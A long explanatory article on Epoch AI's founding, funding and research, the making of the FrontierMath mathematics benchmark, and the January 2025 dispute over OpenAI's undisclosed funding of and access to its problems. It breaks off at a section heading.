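# Epoch AI, OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, and the founding of Mechanize

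## Epoch AI, its funders and its purpose, 2022 to early 2024

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that gathers data on artificial intelligence, measures what AI models can do and forecasts how fast they will improve. Most of its donations have come from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, through its programme on risks from advanced AI. In 2025 two episodes led people who worry about those risks to argue that the money had helped to speed AI up. In January it emerged that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and could see most of the problems. Epoch had told this only to contributing mathematicians who asked. In April three Epoch researchers launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Whether anyone was let down in either case depends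 partly on what Epoch had said about itself when raising money.

### Founding and first work

Epoch began as a spare-time project. Jaime Sevilla, a Spaniard with degrees in mathematics and computer engineering, started a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and was surprised to find nobody systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos, who had heard him give a talk on AI at their old high school, went through hundreds of papers and recorded how much computing power and data each significant model had needed. Henshall (2024) reported in the TIME article *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* that Sevilla then paused his doctorate and called for volunteers. The group published its findings in early 2022. At a retreat that April, its members decided to become an organisation and chose the name with the help of a Twitter poll.

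The resulting paper is still the best example of what Epoch does. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952, and estimated the training compute of each, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train it. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date, so that the slope of a line gives a doubling time. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, which is growth of roughly one and a half times a year. That is close to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the density of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. From 2010 on, compute doubled in just under six months, growing more than four times a year.

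The paper also describes a separate group of very large models, trained by big companies and beginning with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015. Their training compute started about a hundred times above the main trend and doubled more slowly, about every ten months. This finding is less certain because it rests on 16 models, which the researchers first picked out by intuition and justified statistically afterwards. They wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. Still, it helped to explain why earlier estimates disagreed. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, writing on OpenAI's blog in 2018, had found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems, while a later analysis by Alex Lyzhov put it at more than two years. Both analyses had few data points and assumed a single trend.

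In June 2022 Epoch introduced itself on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and many of its members rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Epoch's seven founders were Sevilla (director), Tamay Besiroglu (associate director), Villalobos, Lennart Heim, Marius Hobbhahn, Anson Ho and Eduardo Infante-Roldán. Hobbhahn later left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Besiroglu left for Mechanize, as Sevilla noted in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025).

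The founders said their mission was to "clarify when and how TAI capabilities will be developed". TAI stands for transformative AI, which they defined as AI that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. They expected the answers to inform the strategy of grantmakers, policy-makers and technical researchers. They planned to collect and extrapolate data on machine learning, and to use methods from economics and statistics to build quantitative models of when advanced AI would arrive.

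Both lines produced results quickly. In November 2022 Epoch researchers compared the growth in training data with the stock of useful data and warned that developers might soon run short. Another of their models gave a 50% chance that by 2033 there would be AI that could transform society if widely available, though Henshall reported that the staff's own guesses ran from a decade to a century away. The Dutch government and a British-commissioned report on AI safety cited Epoch's work. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both set stricter rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Heim, by then at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, told TIME that Epoch's database had been an invaluable resource for such efforts, though he was a founder of Epoch and still had ties to it.

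### The grants and the appeal for more

Before Epoch had a name, Open Philanthropy recommended a $42,000 grant to the charity AI Safety Support to expand Sevilla's research group. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, became one of Epoch's two named advisers. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and administered money for the group.

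The table lists the three grants that followed. Their amounts and purposes come from the pages of the funder, Open Philanthropy: *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, a later notice of general support, and *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations*. The two 2023 dates come from the donor list in Epoch AI's *Our Funding*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
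| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |

Together they total just over $9 million. Epoch also lists $100,000 in March 2023 from Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, and a further Open Philanthropy grant of $4,132,488. Epoch dates that grant to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates it to February 2025.

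Open Philanthropy listed every one of these grants under its focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", which was the reason for having the budget. It described the work more neutrally, writing in 2023 that Epoch studies trends "to better understand the pace of progress in artificial intelligence" and to help forecast advanced AI and its economic effects. General support is money that a charity may spend on any part of its work. Open Philanthropy published no conditions about clients, AI companies or where staff might go next, though a private grant agreement could have contained some.

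Epoch publicly appealed for funding on 2 February 2023, according to the EA Forum's *Epoch AI* page. It had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time posts, and asked for $6.07 million over two years. About $2.64 million was for October 2023 to September 2024, and $3.42 million was for the following twelve months. The budget therefore ran to September 2025, after Mechanize had launched. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy made a grant larger than the full amount Epoch had requested.

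Epoch told donors that it wanted to "enable better governance during this economic transition". It proposed to do so by gathering information on the timing of new developments, by "studying which levers can be used to influence AI progress" and by making trends easier to understand. The second aim is ambiguous, since a lever could slow AI progress or speed it up. Epoch did not promise in either the announcement or the Forum appeal to make AI safer, to slow it down, or to avoid work that might help AI companies. It also did not warn donors that it might do such work. Its closest reference to technical safety was a footnote in the version of *Announcing Epoch* on its own website. The footnote links to an argument that the speed of AI's takeoff matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Given the forum and the sponsors, a donor who read the appeal could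 easily have inferred the missing commitments, and whether that was a fair reading became a large part of the quarrel in 2025.

In Epoch's first weeks, a reader of the announcement asked how it decided what to publish, given that analyses of AI progress might get people "more hyped about scaling up ML models". The reader pointed out that The Economist had featured Epoch's compute data under the title "The blessings of scale". Epoch replied that its policy let any member of staff object to a planned publication. The staff would then discuss it and hold it back if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit. If they could not agree, they would ask trusted partners for advice. They also shared some unpublished work privately.

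Asked how often this screening had mattered, the Epoch representative recalled three in-depth conversations about particular pieces, none of which had led to a substantive change, and at least three occasions on which Epoch had dropped a project or cut information to avoid drawing attention to a topic. So Epoch did screen its work, though informally and mostly before the stage of formal objections. The screening applied to publications. In that exchange, Epoch did not mention commissioned work or giving a company access to material the public could not see, the issues that later started the trouble over FrontierMath.

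### Benchmarks, capabilities and acceleration

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A simple one might have 300 mathematics problems, each with a known answer, and the score would be the share a model gets right. The score is meaningful only if the model has to work the problems out. If the problems or their answers were in its training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may be partly remembering them, and its score will be too high.

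One defence is a holdout set, a portion of the problems whose solutions the benchmark's owner keeps from the developer. Suppose a model gets 60% on the problems its developer has seen and 30% on equally hard ones in the holdout set. The gap is a reason to distrust the 60%. But a small holdout set can only reveal large gaps. With 50 problems, a model whose true score is 30% will commonly score six or seven percentage points higher or lower by chance.

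Developers can also gain from a benchmark without training on it. In hill-climbing, a developer makes several variants of a model, scores each on the benchmark, keeps the changes that raised the score and repeats the process. Some of the gain will be real improvement at the kind of task in the benchmark, and some will come from picking variants that happen to suit those particular problems. A developer that has promised not to train on a benchmark can still use it for hill-climbing, because the problems don't have to enter the training data.

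Capabilities work makes AI systems able to do more, as distinct from work that makes them safer. Acceleration means making more capable AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would. The two often go together, but one can happen with little or none of the other. A team that builds a better training method a week before a rival would have built the same one has done capabilities work but barely accelerated AI. A forecaster who never works on a model could accelerate AI a good deal by persuading an investor to build a data centre. How much an action accelerates AI depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly.

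People also disagree about whether accelerating AI is bad. Chris Leong opened a thread on the EA Forum to criticise Mechanize, and Matthew Barnett, one of its founders, defended acceleration there. He argued that faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people now alive, and he saw no predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. A critic replied that AI was already moving incredibly fast and asked why anyone would speed it up further.

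### Why one measurement has two uses

A government might set a compute threshold for stricter rules at ten times the size of today's largest training run. Developers would cross it in about 20 months if compute doubled every six months, or in about 33 months if it doubled every ten. The growth rate would be useful to an official drafting the rule, but also to a company deciding how many chips to order to keep up with its competitors, and to an investor in the chipmaker. Once Epoch has published the number, it cannot choose who acts on it.

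Epoch has been open about this since at least 2025. In *What is Epoch?* Sevilla called up-to-date data on AI "crucial for decisions in investments, governance and elsewhere", and acknowledged that many of Epoch's projects might help advance the state of the art. Epoch's list of its clients for 2024 to 2026 includes the British government's science and technology department, the EU's AI Office, Google DeepMind, xAI and the investment firm Bridgewater.

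The argument for publishing anyway is that leading AI companies already know their own compute budgets and test results, while officials, journalists and outside researchers do not, and would see AI's progress late and only in part without a group like Epoch. Public measurement should therefore help people who want warning more than people who are building AI. In its 2022 exchange on the Forum, Epoch added that talk about scaling was unlikely to goad major companies into investing much more, because "there are already huge incentives". That is plausible for the largest companies, but weaker for smaller developers and undecided investors, to whom the reader's worry about hype best applied. The benefit of publishing is also uncertain, because a warning prevents harm only if somebody is ready to act on it.

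The balance is harder to strike with benchmarks than with trend data. The public can learn from a hard new benchmark that models have gained an ability that calls for precautions, and a low score can calm exaggerated fears. But a large developer can also learn a lot about its next model from a benchmark it has access to, while it learns little from a table of past training runs. It can test unreleased models as often as it likes, see which kinds of problem they fail on and keep adjusting them to raise their scores, whereas the public usually gets a single score after the model is finished.

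## How FrontierMath was built and announced, 2024

By late 2024, the standard mathematics benchmarks no longer distinguished the leading AI models. Two of the best known were GSM-8K, which consists of school word problems, and MATH, which consists of questions from school competitions. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that the top models scored above 90% on both. At scores this high, a gap of one or two points between models may come from chance, mistakes in the answer key, or contamination. There is also little room to measure improvement, since a model fit for university mathematics and one fit for research could both score in the high nineties.

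Epoch announced FrontierMath as a harder replacement on 8 November 2024, while it was still adding problems. It said a typical problem would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch chose mathematics partly because a program can quickly compare a submitted number with the correct one, whereas somebody has to read an essay to grade it.

### Writers, pay and secrecy

Epoch recruited partly through the effective altruism movement. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking* advertised a job at $200,000 a year, prorated over the roughly seven months Epoch expected the benchmark to take. According to Scientific American, Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, who had recently finished a mathematics doctorate, in September 2024. He became its lead mathematician.

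Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* gives the terms for problem writers. Epoch offered $300 to $1,000 per acceptable question, depending on difficulty. Full-time writers would get a further $2,000 a month, and Epoch expected each to deliver 30 to 100 questions over the project. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems. At the advertised rates, the fees for 300 problems would total between $90,000 and $300,000, before salaries and reviewing.

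More than 60 mathematicians had contributed by November, including professors and people who had written questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. InfoQ's *Epoch AI Unveils FrontierMath* reported that the contributors included 14 olympiad gold medallists and a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that these covered only the confidentiality of the problems. Epoch also told contributors to keep problems and solutions out of email and off Overleaf, an online service for writing up mathematics, and Colab, one for running code, so that the problems wouldn't leak and contaminate future models.

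### How a problem was made

Each FrontierMath problem had to be unpublished, so that no model could recall the solution. Its answer had to be one definite object, such as a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression, which a script could match against the known answer. The problem also had to be what Epoch called "guessproof", meaning that somebody who had not done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of getting it right. This ruled out yes-or-no questions and questions where 0 or 1 is a sensible guess. As a result, many answers are very large, and one published sample has a 25-digit answer.

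Expert reviewers then checked the problems for errors, ambiguities and shortcuts, and rated each problem's difficulty. Glazer described the three ratings in a thread that Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* summarises. The background rating runs from advanced school mathematics to research level. The creativity rating is the estimated number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and the execution rating is the estimated number of hours of calculation after that.

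In the blog post *FrontierMath* (vEnhance, 2024), the olympiad coach Evan Chen explained that setters of human competitions want problems that need a new idea but little calculation and no specialised knowledge, because contestants have only pencil and paper. FrontierMath still required a new idea but dropped the other two limits, since an AI model can run code and has been trained on a great deal of reference material. Chen argued that this lets the benchmark do without proofs. Olympiad answers are often easy to guess, and the marks are for proving them. If a solver has to turn an idea into a working computation, a correct answer is fair evidence that the idea was sound. From what Chen saw, the organisers were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems whose answers a solver might guess by spotting a pattern.

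Others had doubts about the format. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025, an IMO silver medallist who had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers said it had been surprisingly hard to make them creative, and suspected that many FrontierMath problems also followed familiar patterns. A contributor replied that some problems were much easier to guess than others, and that not every writer had considered it critical to prevent guessing.

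Reviewers also missed many errors. Epoch had a random subsample of problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20, a rate it called comparable to other major benchmarks. That was a large underestimate, since an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The first of the public sample problems contained a faulty formula that apparently nobody reported for four months.

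### A sample problem worked through

Epoch published five samples with full solutions, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The easiest in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* concerns the equation

x³y + y³z + z³x = 0.

The solver has to count its solutions when x, y and z come from a finite number system with 5¹⁸ (about 3.8 trillion) elements.

A simple example is a system of five elements, the numbers 0 to 4, in which every sum or product is replaced by its remainder on division by 5. Here x = 3, y = 2, z = 1 is a solution, because the left side comes to 54 + 8 + 3 = 65, which is divisible by 5. Multiplying all three numbers by the same nonzero factor gives another solution, but the problem counts all such multiples as one and excludes the case where x, y and z are all zero. Trying every combination yields 6 solutions. A short program finds 26 and 126 solutions in similar systems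 with 25 and 125 elements, though those elements are more complicated than remainders.

With 3.8 trillion elements, nobody can try every combination. Extrapolating from the small cases also gives the wrong answer. They suggest that the number of solutions is always one more than the number of elements, which is off by more than 11 million here.

What the solver needs is a theorem associated with the mathematician André Weil. For a smooth curve of this kind, the number of solutions in the system with 5ⁿ elements is

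5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + α₂ⁿ + α₃ⁿ + α₄ⁿ + α₅ⁿ + α₆ⁿ),

where the six α's are fixed complex numbers of size √5 that come in three mirror-image pairs. The counts of 6, 26 and 126 mean that the bracket is zero for n = 1, 2 and 3. That is enough to determine the α's, which turn out to be the six numbers whose sixth power is −125. For n = 18, each term in the bracket is therefore (−125)³, or −1,953,125. The six terms add up to −11,718,750, and the answer is

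5¹⁸ + 1 + 11,718,750 = 3,814,708,984,376.

In Epoch's tests, a model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer. The model earns one point on this problem if its function computes 5¹⁸ + 6 × 5⁹ + 1. It gets no credit for the tempting answer, 5¹⁸ + 1, even though that is only about 0.0003% too low.

A model earns the same point for a correct number however it reached it. The published solution also includes a check that the curve is smooth and an argument that no other set of α's fits the three counts. A model could assume both facts and still earn the point, whereas an olympiad marker would want to see the argument.

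### What the public heard in November

For the launch, Epoch tested six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It gave them ample time to think and let them write code, check intermediate results and try again. None solved more than 2% of the problems. The scores were too low to separate the models of 2024, but the benchmark had room to measure later progress.

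Epoch supported its description of the difficulty with reactions from Fields medallists. Timothy Gowers had looked at some of the problems and had no idea how to solve them. Terence Tao thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". *o3 oh my*, a December round-up of reactions, quotes Tao's remark. Both men had been looking at research-level problems, the hardest part of the benchmark. Besiroglu and colleagues said so when they introduced the quotations, but they gave no breakdown of the whole set by difficulty, so a reader could easily think the two men were describing a typical problem.

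The other selling point was secrecy. Epoch described the problems as novel and unpublished, and released only the five samples. Ars Technica reported that the questions were kept unpublished so that AI companies could not train against them. A Hacker News commenter from outside Epoch went further, writing that the questions and answers would remain fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. Epoch had not yet publicly disclosed that OpenAI had access to most of the questions and answers.

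### The o3 announcement

In a livestream on 20 December 2024, six weeks after FrontierMath's launch, OpenAI presented o3, a new reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Willison's live blog, Mark Chen, OpenAI's senior vice-president of research, took over from chief executive Sam Altman to go through the test results. The presenters called FrontierMath the toughest mathematical benchmark of the time and stressed that its problems were unpublished, according to a transcript on Coconote. OpenAI's chart showed o3 scoring 25.2% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 2.0%.

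Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the problems were "held-out" and listed FrontierMath among test sets "strongly guaranteed to be uncontaminated". Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, was impressed. His median forecast had been that a model would reach 25% at the end of 2025, so o3 was about a year early. Glazer was shocked. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Glazer, asked about the score the next day, expected o3 to "crush the IMO".

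It was hard to tell how much of the jump came from a better model rather than more computing power spent on each answer. On stage, OpenAI attributed the score to "aggressive test time settings" without giving details. Its chart showed o3's result as a dark bar at about 7% and a light bar at 25%, and a post on the announcement, *o3*, complained that OpenAI had not explained the light one. The author guessed that the dark bar showed the score from a single attempt, and the light bar the score from something like taking the most common answer among 128 attempts. Taking the most common answer can raise a score considerably, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the guess was correct, 7% was the fairest figure to compare with the earlier 2%. Glazer wrote in 2025 that Epoch did not know the reason for OpenAI's higher scores either.

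The sets of problems may have differed too. Epoch's original results used the 22 October version of FrontierMath, and OpenAI reported o3's score on the 26 November version. This probably mattered little, given the large gap between the scores.

### Which problems had o3 solved?

The mix of difficulty mattered more, and OpenAI had not reported it. Glazer described it on 21 December, the day after the livestream. A quarter of the problems were Tier 1, at the level of the IMO or a very strong undergraduate. Half were Tier 2, which required a serious graduate-level background. The remaining quarter were Tier 3, research problems that required experience in the relevant field. Glazer said problems in any tier could take experts hours or days.

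A score of 25.2% on such a set can mean very different things depending on which tiers the correct answers come from. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch as saying the November version had 180 problems, so o3 had solved about 45. If the tier proportions held exactly in that version, Tier 1 also contained 45 problems. Judging by the score alone, o3 could have solved every olympiad-level problem and nothing harder. The table compares that extreme with a split of 40%, 50% and 10% across the tiers, based on figures Glazer gave later.

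| Tier | Problems out of 180 | Solved, if all were in Tier 1 | Solved, on a 40/50/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: olympiad or top undergraduate | 45 | 45 | 18 |
| 2: graduate | 90 | 0 | 22 or 23 |
| 3: research | 45 | 0 | 4 or 5 |

In the first case, o3 would have been a superb olympiad contestant, and Tao's and Gowers's remarks about research-level problems would not have applied to its score. In the second, it would already have been getting some research problems right. Readers could not tell on the day which was true. *o3* at first called the problems "really hard". Its author later learned of the tiers and added a correction saying that most of the problems were easier than the author had thought.

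In a thread on 21 December, Glazer wrote that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers, though it probably still struggled with the hardest Tier 3 problems. He and Besiroglu were by then recruiting mathematicians for a harder Tier 4, in which teams of one to three specialists would spend six weeks on each problem.

The 40/50/10 split comes from a later thread in which Glazer described the problems that Epoch had "seen models solve". He did not limit it to o3, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide to o3's results. If the split held for o3, the model would have solved about 40% of Tier 1, 25% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3. Even 10% on Tier 3 would have been striking in a month when every other model was below 2% on the whole set.

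But Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". He did not explain what he meant, and when Second Thoughts asked him, he had not replied by the time of publication. Second Thoughts guessed that a model that knows many facts and tricks, and makes many attempts, can sometimes stumble on a trick that works. On the curve problem, for example, a model would get credit for submitting 3,814,708,984,376 even if it had recalled Weil's formula and fitted it to the three small counts without checking whether the theorem applied.

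## The dispute over OpenAI's undisclosed funding, January 2025

On 20 December 2024, about seven hours before OpenAI presented o3, Epoch posted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper on the preprint server arXiv. It included a new sentence: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The four earlier versions, dating back to early November, had not mentioned OpenAI. Besiroglu also thanked OpenAI on Twitter that day, writing that the company had recently allowed Epoch to make the support public.

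"Support" could have meant money, advice or free use of OpenAI's models. Epoch did not add that OpenAI owned the problems or could read most of the solutions.

### From Meemi's post to Epoch's statement

The argument started about four weeks later, when a user called Meemi posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Anyone could check some of the post's claims, such as the missing acknowledgement in the paper's first four versions, but others rested on what Meemi had heard or inferred. Meemi believed that many contributors, including some of the paper's named authors, did not know OpenAI was paying. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for validation (testing a model during its development). Meemi knew of no agreement that stopped the company from training on them. Meemi also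 guessed, wrongly, that Epoch had posted the fifth version just after the o3 announcement, and corrected this after comparing the times.

Besiroglu apologized in the comments. He confirmed that OpenAI had paid and that it had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. He wrote that a contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have made openness with contributors "a non-negotiable part of our agreement with OpenAI". Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but it had not done so systematically and had not named the lab.

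Glazer confirmed on Reddit that OpenAI had the dataset and had used it to test o3 in-house. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes him as saying that he thought the 25% score was "legit" but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 independently.

On 21 January, Fortune published *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), which identified Meemi as an Epoch contractor. OpenAI had not yet told the magazine whether it had used its access when training o3. By 24 January, both organisations had given fuller accounts. Epoch published a clarifying statement, and Nat McAleese, who had called the problems "held-out" in December, replied for OpenAI on Twitter.

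### The contract

Most of what outsiders know about the contract comes from that statement, in which Epoch AI disclosed the following terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems.
- Epoch may test any developer's models on the problems and publish the results, but it may not share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
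- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly.
- Epoch was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

OpenAI had supplied technical expertise as well as money, and had commissioned another, even harder set of problems. Epoch added in a footnote that Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, had paid for a pilot. A LessWrong commenter who had advised on the pilot recalled that Epoch was then concentrating on olympiad-level problems, and claimed to have made the main recommendation to move to research-level problems.

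Clients usually own the work they commission, as Epoch pointed out, and these terms would be normal for a private test. They are harder to justify for a benchmark that Epoch offered to the whole field. OpenAI could run FrontierMath on an unreleased model whenever it liked, while Google and Anthropic needed OpenAI's written consent to obtain the commissioned problems and so depended on Epoch to run the test for them.

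The permission clause only partly explains Epoch's silence. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch but did not receive it until shortly before the o3 announcement. It could have postponed the launch, but went ahead without naming its sponsor. When permission came, Epoch announced the partnership but did not say who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. It admitted this omission in its January statement and gave no reason for it.

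### What the benchmark may have cost

Epoch did not disclose the price. A LessWrong commenter, Flying buttress, used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, but Epoch said a few days later that the commission was for 300. The last column of the table recalculates the estimate using 300 problems.

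| Case | Assumptions, besides about $100,000 for a project lead | 1,000 problems | 300 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $300 per problem | $0.40 million | $0.19 million |
| Middle | $500 per problem, 10 full-time writers for three months, 30% overhead | $0.86 million | $0.40 million |
| High | $1,000 per problem, 60 full-time writers for three months, 50% overhead | $2.19 million | $1.14 million |

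These figures are guesses at what Epoch spent, and they leave out the harder set. OpenAI may have paid more. But if it paid close to these amounts, the payment was small compared with the roughly $9 million that Open Philanthropy had granted Epoch by April 2023.

Flying buttress also suspected that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and that Epoch would not have worked on one otherwise. Epoch says it saw a need for harder problems and approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI. Both accounts could be partly right, since Epoch may have wanted the project but still needed a rich sponsor.

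### Statements that did not fit together

Between December and late January, Epoch and its staff gave conflicting answers to four questions.

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could Epoch tell contributors who was paying? | Besiroglu, January: the contract barred Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data | Epoch's statement: Epoch could tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work |
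| Did the holdout set exist? | Besiroglu, January: OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems, except for a holdout set it had not seen | Glazer, January: Epoch was still developing the set. Epoch's statement: Epoch was finalising it |
| Would OpenAI see the holdout problems? | Glazer, January: OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to them | Epoch's statement: OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions |
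| Who paid for the holdout set? | Besiroglu, 20 December: its funding was independent | Epoch's statement: OpenAI had commissioned the problems and would own them |

The answers about contributors are compatible if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but let it mention an unnamed AI company. Besiroglu's apology supports this reading, because he said Epoch had told some mathematicians that much. The contract therefore did not prevent Epoch from telling the others about the industry funding. It is unclear whether Epoch could also have told them that the company would receive their solutions, which probably mattered more to many of them.

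The conflict over the holdout set mattered most for judging o3. Epoch had nothing ready to check the 25.2% score with, but readers of Besiroglu's comment would have concluded that it could check the score at once. He wrote that the set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", and he kept the present tense when he edited the comment to clarify what OpenAI could see. LessWrong readers soon put his wording next to Glazer's, but the mistaken impression lasted. On 26 January Jason Rute, an AI researcher who thought critics were being too hard on Epoch, was still defending it by citing a holdout set that OpenAI had "never seen".

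Glazer had promised that the test on the holdout set would be "airtight". He may have meant that OpenAI would receive the problems only after Epoch had tested o3 on them. Epoch did not say when it would give OpenAI the problems, and a company that has them before the test can pay someone to solve them.

Nobody has reconciled the two accounts of who paid. Meemi noticed the contradiction as soon as the statement appeared. Perhaps Epoch had planned to fund the holdout set separately and the plan changed. Either way, OpenAI owned the problems, so the check was independent only if Epoch kept 50 solutions to itself.

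### The verbal agreement and OpenAI's reply

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. One reader told him to get it in writing, and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. A FrontierMath contributor doubted that a written promise would be much better, because it was unclear how anyone would check it and because people often fail to notice that they are training on test data. Another reader answered that a binding promise would at least increase OpenAI's legal risk if a whistleblower later showed that it had cheated.

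Several people also thought the promise was too narrow because it did not rule out hill-climbing. In *bruce's Shortform* on the EA Forum, bruce asked how confident Epoch was that OpenAI would respect the agreement in this broader sense, and what Epoch had done before signing to get a firmer commitment. Epoch answered neither question in its statement, which described ownership and access in some detail but did not mention the verbal agreement.

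McAleese's reply for OpenAI covered more than the agreement did. He wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". He said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after freezing the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce. If so, OpenAI neither trained o3 on the problems nor used them for hill-climbing.

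This is believable because, as one LessWrong commenter pointed out, Epoch had begun creating the problems only around September, which left OpenAI little time to use them before it presented o3 in December. Still, the only evidence was an employee's word about two models, and OpenAI would go on owning the problems while it built the next ones. Meemi accepted that spreading the rumour about validation had been misleading if McAleese was right, but expected OpenAI to use the problems to guide later models.

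### Concealment from the public

Rute and other users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, discussed the affair in *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025). Rute asked what had offended people most, and suggested, among other things, the secrecy, OpenAI's power, and the failure to tell the mathematicians how the company would use their work. People were making different complaints, and no single remedy would have met them all. For example, OpenAI would have had the same access even if Epoch had published the whole contract in November, and Epoch would still have failed to inform contributors if OpenAI had never opened the files.

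The case against Epoch for concealment is strong. Epoch had marketed FrontierMath as a way to eliminate worries about contamination, and Meemi thought Epoch's later admission that it had not "communicated clearly enough" understated the problem. Besiroglu defended OpenAI employees who had described the problems as strongly held out, saying that this matched Epoch's understanding. The description was accurate if it meant that OpenAI had not trained on the problems, but most readers would have taken it to mean that OpenAI did not have them.

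Critics disagreed about whether the hidden funding or the hidden access was worse. One LessWrong reader objected only to Epoch's hiding the funding and access, not to the arrangements themselves, and predicted that people would stop trusting Epoch. Another thought the hidden funding was fairly minor but came to see the hidden access as "kind of a big deal", because Epoch had presented the benchmark as one that no company could use for hill-climbing.

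Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had lent his name to the benchmark and had told the journal Science that if AI could get anywhere on the problems it was "game over for mathematicians". He now felt tricked by the secrecy and called the whole affair a publicity stunt. A few hours later he added that he did not want an apology and found it rather funny. Rute thought Buzzard had a different reason to feel tricked, which was that Epoch had made the whole benchmark sound like research mathematics when about a quarter of it was not.

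Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, faulted the company instead. He told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful", and that it should disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and any direct or indirect training on the material. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wrote of "the collapse of Frontier Math".

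Some of this went beyond the evidence. Nobody had shown that o3's score was false, so it was too early to speak of a collapse. Epoch had also asked OpenAI before the launch for permission to name it, which it would have had little reason to do if it had set out to stage a publicity stunt for a hidden sponsor. But OpenAI did get the publicity, and the terms of its permission left the public with an incomplete story on the day of the o3 announcement.

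Rute defended Epoch by writing that mathematicians had for years loosely trusted OpenAI and Google when the companies said they tried not to train on public benchmarks, which anybody could download. He asked why mathematicians should suddenly distrust OpenAI over FrontierMath. This is a fair reply to people who assumed OpenAI had cheated, but a weaker defense of Epoch. Everyone knows that developers can see a public benchmark and can discount the scores accordingly, but people did not know there was any reason to discount FrontierMath scores.

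Joseph Myers, another participant, explained why mathematicians in particular took it badly. They normally acknowledge research grants in their papers, and anyone can look up the grants in public databases. He also wrote that AI companies had a record of questionable practices in gathering training data, so outsiders naturally suspected that a company with access to useful data might train on it.

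A commenter on the donation site Manifund also objected that Epoch's fundraising appeal there attributed roughly 75% of its funding to Open Philanthropy and the rest to donors, other organisations and "service agreements with collaborators". Few donors would have guessed that the last phrase could cover a contract with OpenAI.

### What contributors had not agreed to

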